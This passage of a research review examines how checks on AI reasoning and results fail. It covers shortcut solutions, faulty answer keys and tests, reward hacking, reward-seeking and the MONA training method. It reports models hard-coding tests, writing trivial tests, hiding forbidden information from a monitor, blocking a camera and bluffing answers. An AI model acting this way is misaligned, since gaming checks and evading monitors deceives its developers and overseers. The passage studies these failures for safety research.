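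## What mistakes get past a check on results?

A check on results can expose a mistake that a system shares with all its judges, because it doesn't depend on anyone finding an argument convincing. But it can miss a mistake when bad reasoning gives the right answer, when the answer key or test contains errors, or when the supervisor doesn't check the cases where a false belief does harm.

### Right answers by way of shortcuts

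In the 2022 comparison on grade-school problems, up to a fifth of right answers came from reasoning with a wrong step. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for a related fault in solutions to much harder science and maths problems. They call a solution hacked if its final answer is right but an essential step replaces the reasoning the problem was meant to test with a shortcut that doesn't establish the answer. A solution doesn't count as hacked just because its method differs from the official one.

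Trying out a candidate answer is a mistake in some solutions and acceptable in others. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt, recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass, as the problem required, and stopped. It did not calculate the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. A solution to a similar problem also tried out a candidate metal, iron, but it first derived an equation from the data and used it to exclude the other candidates, so the researchers count it as clean.

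Specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions blind, one specialist to each solution, and judged 35.2% of them to be hacked. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that an automated auditor had already flagged, so this figure doesn't estimate how common hacks are. To measure that, the team had a panel of three AI models vote on each solution without seeing the official answer. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

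Those percentages include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among eleven models' right answers to the harder problems, the hacked share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model included for comparison. Leaving out the hacked answers also changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1%, but only 38.0% of its solutions were both right and not hacked, compared with 41.7% for Kimi K3.

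The panel agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but that follows only where hacks are common. At these error rates, false alarms outnumber misses when fewer than about 30% of solutions are really hacked, and the panel's figures for seven of the eleven models are below 30%. Its false alarms must be much rarer on textbook problems, where it flagged almost nothing. The rise with difficulty is therefore easier to trust than any single percentage.

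Some of the mistakes were missed because a judge can find them only by redoing the work. One solution included the claim that an exhaustive check had shown a number to be prime. An early version of the detector accepted the claim, but the specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

### Is every shortcut a mistake?

One of the problems gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, checked which nearby odd numbers were prime, and multiplied runs of six of those primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proved that the model had found the right ones. Someone who only needs the factors therefore has no reason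 to mark the model down, though someone testing its number theory does.

Another problem asks for the longest route that visits 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and then applied it to 1,038. The complaint is much stronger here, because nothing in the solution would have shown it if the formula had held only for small numbers.

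Many of the hacks also look more like bluffs than sincere mistakes. Before proposing one answer, a model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed." The researchers told three models to derive their answers properly or say that they couldn't. Under the strictest version of the instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both right and clean fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Apparently the models could tell, at least sometimes, that they were guessing. A model with a sincere false belief would have no reason to decline, so an instruction like this wouldn't remove its mistake.

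### Why a pass means less on hard problems

Suppose a share *p* of a model's solutions is sound. Sound solutions pass the check with probability *t* and unsound ones with probability *f*. Out of all solutions, *pt* are sound and pass, while (1 − *p*)*f* are unsound and pass anyway. The chance that a passing solution is sound is therefore

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{passes})=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

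Let every sound solution pass (*t* = 1) and one unsound solution in ten pass by luck (*f* = 0.1). As problems get harder, *p* falls.

| Solutions that are sound | Solutions that pass | Passing solutions that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 98% |
| 20% | 28% | 71% |
| 2% | 12% | 17% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. On the hardest problems, most passes are lucky because so many of the solutions are unsound. *f* would have to drop from 10% to about 0.2% for 90% of the passes in the bottom row to be sound.

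How low *f* can go depends partly on the form of the answer. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a blind guess at six large primes is almost never right. Ren and colleagues found the fewest hacks, 16%, on PHYBench, one of their hardest sets of problems. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that whole numbers and names of compounds may be easier to guess and check than formulas.

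Stronger models also seem to guess better. GPT-4.1's hacked solutions ended in the right answer only 7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the reported figures imply about 43%, slightly higher than the 42% for its clean solutions. A right answer from that model was no evidence at all that it had avoided a shortcut. (These rates aren't quite *f* and *t*, because "clean" solutions include honest attempts that went wrong.)

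Some evidence suggests the same drift in judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker with no answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Checks with a key may deteriorate in the same way, but this is still a hypothesis.

A supervisor can make this kind of luck much less likely by testing the same method on several problems. With *f* = 0.1, an unsound method passes three independent problems only once in a thousand tries. Even if just 2% of methods are sound, about 95% of those that pass all three will be. A few more fractions would quickly expose the pupil who crossed out the sixes in 16/64. But the passes won't be independent if the method happens to work on every problem in the test.

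### Wrong keys and incomplete tests

Answer keys for hard questions are unreliable. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They passed only 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the explanation, which isn't scored, but where the question or answer had changed, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the revised version. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%.

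Some of that gain comes from clearer questions, which are easier to answer, rather than from better answer keys. The reviewers also used AI models to cross-check answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the new key could still be biased towards beliefs that the models share.

One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A "draft" model proposes the next word fragment, and a "target" model accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely each model thinks it is:

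$$\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right).$$

The question is how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the target always accepts. The answer in the original key was less than 1, because its author had confused the theory with small rounding differences between chips' calculations.

Suppose a developer trained a model on that question with the original key, and the model gave the correct answer, "exactly 1", in six of eight attempts and "less than 1" in the other two. Each wrong answer would have an advantage of +1.73 and each right one −0.58, so training would discourage the correct answer, even though the model gave it most of the time.

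In programming, tests take the place of the answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model sees the description of a problem and the existing code, and its fix has to pass tests that it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

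In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so working fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

Because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, 59.4% is surely higher than the rate for the whole benchmark. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because those would mostly be in tasks that models pass.

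METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked instead at fixes that passed the tests. It asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would real contributions, without telling them who or what had written them. Even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. The adjustment was large, because they approved only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had accepted.

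Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which suggests a mistake about how the program works. Others were only badly written. The maintainers also couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to criticism. So the study shows that passing the tests is a poor proxy for an acceptable fix, but it provides much less evidence about how many of the failures were sincere mistakes.

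METR found valid fixes that the tests had rejected on only 1 of 27 problems. That seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%, but neither sample was random, and unfair tests should be more common among the tasks that strong models keep failing.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation because a second audit found about 30% of the benchmark's tasks broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers named most often was tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed some of the broken ones.

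A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original fix. In the first audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests checked for an option that the description did not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the option from the project's later release notes.

### Training on errors

Earlier studies had reported that models learn well even when every answer in the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They checked the data behind the claim and found that about 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed the correct answers and trained a small Qwen maths model on the rest, which were mistakes the same model had made before training.

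The model's accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than that of a version rewarded just for putting any answer in a box. When the researchers allowed several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. They describe a loop of confirmation bias, in which the model earned reward by repeating errors it already tended to make.

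A key of random numbers reduced accuracy even more, leaving the model less accurate than before training, but that kind of failure is easy to notice. When a key agrees with the model's own mistakes, the model gets steady rewards, and a developer who watches only the rewards has little reason to suspect a problem.

Ordinary human errors do similar harm. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected versions were 5 to 12 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the originals.

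Sometimes the answer key is right but the program that compares answers with it is too tolerant. Gupta and Joshi mention a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Suppose a model calculates the number of posts in a fence by dividing the fence's length by the gap between posts, and forgets the extra post at the end. For a 20-metre fence with a post every metre, it answers 20 instead of 21, and the checker marks it wrong. For a 20-kilometre fence with the same spacing, it answers 20,000 instead of 20,001 and gets full reward.

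### Cases that the results leave out

If every fence in training were that long, nothing would count against the model's belief. Even with a perfect answer key and a perfect checker, a false belief can go undetected if it gives the right answer in every case that anyone checks.

Gupta and Joshi's review covers a puzzle benchmark in which a model can pass the check without finding the right rule. The model sees labelled examples and has to work out the rule behind the labels, but the checker tests only whether its answer gives those examples the right labels. Suppose the true rule is "red and round", and objects A, C and F fit it. The answer "A, C and F" then scores as well as the rule, although it is useless for a new object. After reinforcement learning, models gave lists like this instead of rules, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In training, the models' rewards and their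 true performance began to diverge after about 250 steps. They did not diverge with a stricter checker, which used versions of the puzzle with the same structure.

A list of labels may be a deliberate way to get past the checker, so it isn't clearly a false belief. A model would be sincerely mistaken if it concluded that the rule was "red" when it was actually "round", because every red object it had seen was also round. It has found a real pattern, and its answers will be right until it meets a red square. Collecting more results under the same conditions won't help, because a thousand more round red objects would fit both rules. A judge who reads the model's rule can ask about red squares before any turn up.

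Developers can also form mistaken beliefs about their own methods that pass a check on results. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training a Qwen maths model on random rewards raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Someone who looked only at that test could have concluded that random rewards teach mathematics. But the gains largely vanished on a contest from 2025, and models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, while a Llama model could do so for fewer than 4%.

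## Does rewarding results invite gaming, and does withholding them stop it?

A wrong answer key or an untested case can hide a mistake by accident. Training on results also steers a model towards whatever weaknesses the measure has. Ought made this its main safety argument for supervising process. Nobody can fully specify a long-term objective such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. Developers therefore reward a proxy, and proxies don't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution becomes an easier way to raise the score than doing the work, Ought expects a model to do it eventually.

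Ought also expected developers to drift towards rewarding results even if they started with process. Training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, but it also changes what each component does, until people can no longer interpret the components separately. A process-based system could resist this by evaluating every proposed change and rejecting those that make it harder to understand. Ought conceded that this would protect only individual systems, and didn't explain why a company losing to competitors on the metric would keep such a rule.

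How much gaming to expect depends on the gap between the goal and the measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it as

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{*}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y),$$

where *x* is the task, *y* the model's output, *r*\* its value by the developers' true objective and *r̃* the reward they actually use. In a board game the gap can be zero, because the rules define winning. For a maths problem with a known answer, the reward can be right about the answer and still give a valid proof and an invented one the same score.

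### Does the model aim at the grader?

Current models do exploit such gaps. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that they routinely do things such as hard-coding test cases, training on the test set and playing down problems to score well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one that involved self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

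A model can pick up habits like these without any notion of a grader, the automated process that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures a more specific tendency called reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal this, because a model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that follows the grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

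The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish. The models were snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They broke the promise this often:

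| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Later snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as double quotation marks. On average, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users or developers, but their choices between two non-grader authorities changed little. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

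The trend varied between tests, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Both results could be right, because the models and their training differ. If so, training on results can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

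The variety of training tasks might help explain the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

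A simplified calculation shows why training in varied environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model has a habit that works in only one environment, and it starts out 100 times as likely to use this habit as to work out what the grader wants. Both strategies earn full reward there, and each round of training multiplies the weight of a rewarded strategy by 1.1. After 100 rounds in that environment, both have grown equally, so the habit is still 100 times as likely. If the 100 rounds are instead split equally among ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit is rewarded for only ten rounds and grows by a factor of about 2.6. Working out what the grader wants is rewarded in all 100 rounds and grows by a factor of about 13,800, which makes it about 53 times as likely as any one habit.

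The same arithmetic favours any other strategy that works everywhere, including an honest attempt at the task. So variety should favour reward-seeking over honest work mainly where graders reward something other than honest work, or where honest work is harder.

A reward-seeking model can be sincerely mistaken about the grader. For example, the researchers planted false beliefs about the grader in the o3 snapshots, and the later snapshot acted on those beliefs quite consistently. OpenAI describes a model that correctly recognises that a test is about alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) but concludes that it should follow every instruction, when the test rewards refusing dangerous ones. Højmark and colleagues note that further training usually reduces such errors, because the rewards contradict them.

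Further training won't reduce errors that the grader also makes. In 1987, a reward-seeking model graded on heartbeat recordings would have recommended encainide whether or not the recommendation was sincere.

### Rewarding one step at a time

One response is the training restriction described in the first section, which stops later results from influencing how training treats earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

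In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in situation *s* at step *i* learns to choose the action *a* that maximises the reward for that step plus all the rewards it can expect afterwards:

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

Training a model to maximize the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards given less weight, teaches it to plan. If an action at step 1 makes a high score at step 5 more likely, training encourages that action, even if nobody understands why it helps.

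MONA drops the sum and puts a person's or another model's judgement in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a).$$

Here *r*^I is the immediate reward, and *r*^A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the action's results. Training then adjusts the model as if the task had ended at that step. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

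Suppose a model must write tests for a program and then write the program, and the tests count for a tenth as much as the program. Thorough tests and trivial but correct tests each earn 0.09. The program passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones.

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial tests | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

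Ordinary training compares the totals, which encourages trivial tests. MONA compares only the first column when it trains the test-writing step, so it gives the model no reason to prefer trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues call the strategy in this example multi-step reward hacking, because the score depends on at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone. They prove that, in their model of training, a system trained with MONA has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now.

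### Tests, loans and a camera

In the first experiment, a real version of the example, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then a program that was rewarded for passing them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the prompt described it as a bad programmer and asked for incorrect solutions.

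After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For one problem, sorting a list, its only test was the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. That list is already sorted, so the model's program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs for each method, the MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

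The models also made what look like honest errors. One problem asked for a program to capitalise the first and last letter of every word. One of the MONA version's tests expected "Is" where the correct result was "IS". A correct program fails that test, so the conflict shows up in the score. If the model had misread the whole problem, its program could have passed all its tests. MONA removes the incentive to write convenient tests, but here only the judge of the tests could have caught a misreading, by comparing them with the original problem.

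In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of one personal characteristic in the summary. By design, this characteristic predicted the recorded decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for matching the recorded decision and −1 otherwise, a model that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

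With ordinary training, the model scored higher than the permitted information alone allowed, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The summaries were conveying the forbidden information indirectly. When the researchers changed only the forbidden characteristic in the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as the permitted information allowed, and the same change did not affect its score.

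The monitor seems to have contributed little to either result. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its score, so mentioning the characteristic earned reward, but the ordinary model still conveyed it indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the original model already tended not to mention it. The loan experiment is therefore better evidence about cutting off later rewards than about the value of an overseer's approval.

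Approval matters more in the third experiment, a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent (here a simple program, not a language model) earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw one go in. The agent could push in both if it first blocked the camera with a box. For example, the intended solution would earn 0.90 points if it took 10 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes would earn 1.80 if it took 20.

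When the overseer's forecasts were perfect, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. In another test, MONA training corrected an agent that always used the trick at the start, so the method can remove a trick a model already uses as well as keep it from discovering one.

The researchers then added random errors to the forecasts. The one-step agent became less reliable, but even with large errors the researchers could find a planning horizon long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the trick. Because these errors had no consistent direction, they correspond to an overseer who is often wrong in different ways, not to one who holds a false belief.

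The horizon is also a less reliable control than the grid suggests. In the paper's simple decision problem, an agent that considers only the next reward collects a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91.

All three environments were built to make multi-step gaming possible and easy to recognise, so they provide limited evidence about how often it occurs elsewhere. In a fourth environment, two models bid against each other in repeated auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The models tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so they behaved the same under ordinary training as under MONA.

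### Letting results back in

An overseer who has to forecast whether an action will help would like to see the result first. When Farquhar and colleagues allowed this in the loan experiment, the gaming came back. They gave each summary to a separate model that was not being trained, let that model make the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained could no longer coordinate its summaries with its own later decisions, but it learned to write summaries that led the other model to use the forbidden characteristic.

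Results can also affect rewards indirectly. For example, an overseer might consult a prediction market on whether a summary will lead to a good score. Traders who noticed the hidden information would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the summary without knowing why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on the results of the model's actions. At the safe end, overseers ask how they would finish the task from that point. At the other end, they watch the whole task and score the first step by how it turned out, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

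This seems to conflict with the shopping experiment, in which evaluators who saw a simulated result of a purchase trained a more useful assistant. But that experiment dealt with single answers that pleased customers while misleading them, and seeing the result helps an evaluator reject such an answer. When a task takes several steps, showing the evaluator the result also rewards the model for arranging what the evaluator will see. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to withhold results and address misleading single answers in other ways, such as giving human judges better tools.

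Withholding results from training can leave a sincere mistake uncorrected. Suppose an overseer forecast that the heart drugs would save three lives per 100 patients, when they actually led to about five extra deaths, and trained a model with MONA to recommend treatments. Each time the model recommended the drugs, it would earn the approval due to a treatment that saves three lives, even after a thousand patients.

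### Move 37

Withholding results can also preserve a false belief that only the overseer holds. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Top players thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder and only later recognised that it was brilliant. AlphaGo had learned from a reward for winning, which Go's rules define exactly. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have made such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because a human overseer would not have foreseen its advantage.

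If those experts had been the overseers, their sincere mistake would have gone into the training. Outside games, though, people cannot always tell whether a strange and highly rewarded strategy is a discovery like move 37 or a way of exploiting a bad measure, and MONA discourages both.

| Strategy | Overseer's forecast | Measured result | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of a trivial test | No better than for thorough tests | Good | Encourages it | Gives no reason to learn it |
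| Move 37 | Bad | Good | Encourages it | Discourages it |
| Encainide, with deaths compared with placebo | Good | Bad | Discourages it | Encourages it |

MONA allows a model to do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model will do at least as well as an expert if it always picks the action with the highest approval, and if the approval for each action equals what the expert could really expect to achieve by taking over afterwards. An overseer who wrongly believes that encainide helps patients will misjudge that value, so the guarantee no longer applies.

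### Objections to the method

Steven Byrnes criticised Karnofsky's version of the idea before the MONA experiments. He accepts that it removes one route to dangerous behaviour, because training never rewards a model for gaining money or influence in the world and then using that to score well. His main practical complaint is that the resulting AI would accomplish very little.

Byrnes gives the example of an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. This might be just what the project needs, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't know that. The AI acts only to get approval, so to get useful work from it, the auditor has to pick this email out of perhaps a thousand similarly reasonable proposals as the one that would move the project forward. Byrnes thinks that could take nearly as much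 work as redoing the project. The problem is especially bad for steps meant to gather information, because their value depends on what the AI already knows and what it is still unsure about.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback but reply that judging a plan is usually easier than devising it, that the AI can explain its proposals, and that overseers can put a lot of effort into forecasts during training, even commissioning whole research projects. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first. They intend it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, when missing a bad strategy might do more harm than finding a brilliant one would do good. None of their experiments measures the drawback on work as long or as open-ended as designing an aeroplane.

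Byrnes also doubts that rewarding single steps produces a model whose goals concern only single steps. To predict what an auditor will approve, a model has to anticipate where a step is likely to lead, because the auditor's opinion depends partly on that. The model could come to have some of those future outcomes as goals in their own right. As long as the outcomes coincide with approval, training will strengthen those goals. The goals may conflict with approval only in a new situation, where a capable AI could do serious harm before further training corrected it. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to rule this out. MONA removes a reason for multi-step gaming, but a model might still game a task because of a goal or character it acquired in another way.

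Byrnes's remaining objection is that he expects auditors who give higher scores to steps with convincing explanations to get more elaborate explanations, which gradually turn into manipulation, with outright falsehoods wherever the auditors can't check. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations make it easier to game a single step, and that MONA can't stop a model from telling people what they already believe.

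This objection matters more for sincere mistakes than for catastrophe, which was Byrnes's main concern. Under MONA, any reward for effects beyond the current step comes from someone's forecast, so a model gains from being persuasive at every step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately. Smaller steps would make it easier to check whether a cited trial exists or a calculation is right, but they give an auditor little reason to doubt a premise that seems obvious.

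## How can known results correct the judging of reasoning?

An auditor who finds a premise obvious may doubt it after seeing the result it led to. Lightman's team relied on this when it used known answers to pick out convincing wrong solutions for its labellers. Hybrid supervision, which is any scheme that uses both judgements of reasoning and ground truth, can take other forms. Developers can calculate step labels from results, count a judge's score only when the result is right, or keep results out of training and use them to test the judge. In mathematics, they can also have a program check every step.

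### Working out step labels from results

Human step labels are expensive, and they contain whatever the labellers believe. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a calculation. To label a step, a language model (the "completer") takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times. A program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft score is the share of continuations that get there:

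$$\text{soft score}=\frac{\text{continuations that reach the known answer}}{\text{all continuations}}.$$

The hard version is more lenient. It labels a step good if at least one continuation reaches the known answer, and bad otherwise. The main experiments used hard labels and eight continuations per step.

Suppose the problem is to find the price of six tickets at £19 each, which is £114. One solution begins, "Six tickets at £20 would cost £120." Seven of its eight continuations subtract £6 and get £114, and one subtracts £1 by mistake. The soft score is 7/8 and the hard label is "good". Another solution begins, "Six tickets at £20 would cost £130." Seven of its eight continuations subtract £6 and get £124. The eighth miscalculates 130 − 6 as 114, which cancels the earlier error and gives the right answer. The soft score is 1/8, but the hard label is still "good".

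Soft scores don't help catch the mistake of a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes. That step leaves 1/4, so all eight continuations will probably end with 1/4 and the step will score 1. A pupil who correctly halves both numbers to get 8/32 still has to simplify further. If two of the eight continuations from there go wrong, the correct step scores 0.75, which is lower than the score for crossing out the sixes.

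A false belief can get a bad label even if every available judge finds it convincing. In the problem about Alice's and Bob's bags, the finished PRM approved the claim that only five pairs of moves were favourable. A completer that continued from that claim would nearly always end with 1/6. The known answer is 1/3, so the step would get a bad label.

The labels still depend on what the completer believes. If it always makes the same mistake later in the solution, it will fail even when it starts from a correct step, and that step will get a bad label. The labels then show that something is wrong with the solution but not where. The method can locate a false belief only if the completer sometimes avoids it.

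### How good are the labels?

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. They checked the method by hand on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, and adding more continuations made them worse. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect that the extra attempts produced more false positives, which is what the hard rule should do. If the completer has a probability *q* of stumbling on the right answer after a wrong step, the chance that at least one of *N* continuations does so is

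$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

With *q* = 0.1, a wrong step gets a good label 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% of the time with eight.

The resulting PRM was nevertheless useful for picking answers. Choosing among 256 solutions written by a LLaMA2 model, it picked a correct one for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for a majority vote. Its lead was smaller with solutions from a DeepSeek model, at 47.0% compared with 45.3% for the ORM and 45.4% for the majority vote. Training a small Mistral model on the PRM's step scores raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while training it on an ORM's scores raised it to 31.3%.

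That training also eliminated the PRM's advantage over majority voting as a judge. Before it, the PRM's picks from the Mistral model's solutions were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the PRM's picks were right 41.1% of the time and the majority vote 42.3%. The researchers attribute this to the reward model no longer being good enough to supervise the improved model. The change would also fit the earlier argument that training on a judge's scores leaves behind the mistakes the judge can't detect.

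*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares PRMs trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on result-based labels from continuations, labels from a larger AI model acting as judge, or labels from people (PRM800K). Each PRM had to pick the best of eight solutions and, in a separate test, find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The error-finding score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and sound solutions, so a PRM can't do well by rejecting everything or approving everything.

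| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers when picking from eight | Finding the first wrong step (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. They differ only slightly at picking answers, where a plain majority vote (66.2%) beat all three. They differ much more at finding errors, even though the people had labelled fewer than a third as many solutions, all to problems from one dataset.

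Result-based labels did worst on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on them found the first error in only 12% of flawed solutions and recognised only 54% of sound ones, compared with 30% and 86% for human labels. The low figure for sound solutions would be expected if the completer couldn't solve the problems. If it succeeds only one time in ten even from a correct step, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the correct step will be labelled as wrong.

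Another test used only solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. On the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, a PRM trained on the labels from *Math-Shepherd* located the error in 1.2%, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to a confusion about what the labels measure. A PRM should estimate whether a step is correct, but continuations estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer, so crossing out the sixes scores highly even though the step is invalid.

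*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes process advantage verifiers, which score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. If six of eight continuations from before a step succeed, but only three of eight from after it do, the step scores −3/8. This prevents a useless step from getting credit just because the solution was already going well. It wouldn't help with crossing out the sixes, because that step raises the chance of success.

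PRIME (2025) scores reasoning without continuations. Its developers train a reward model only on whether final answers are right, use that model to derive a score for each word fragment, and keep updating it with new results during training. These updates should help the reward model keep up with the AI being trained. Zhang and colleagues tested two PRMs that derive step scores from results in the same way, but did not measure the effect of the updates. Both scored about 31 at finding errors, lower than any PRM in the table above.

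### Keeping only the cases where both agree

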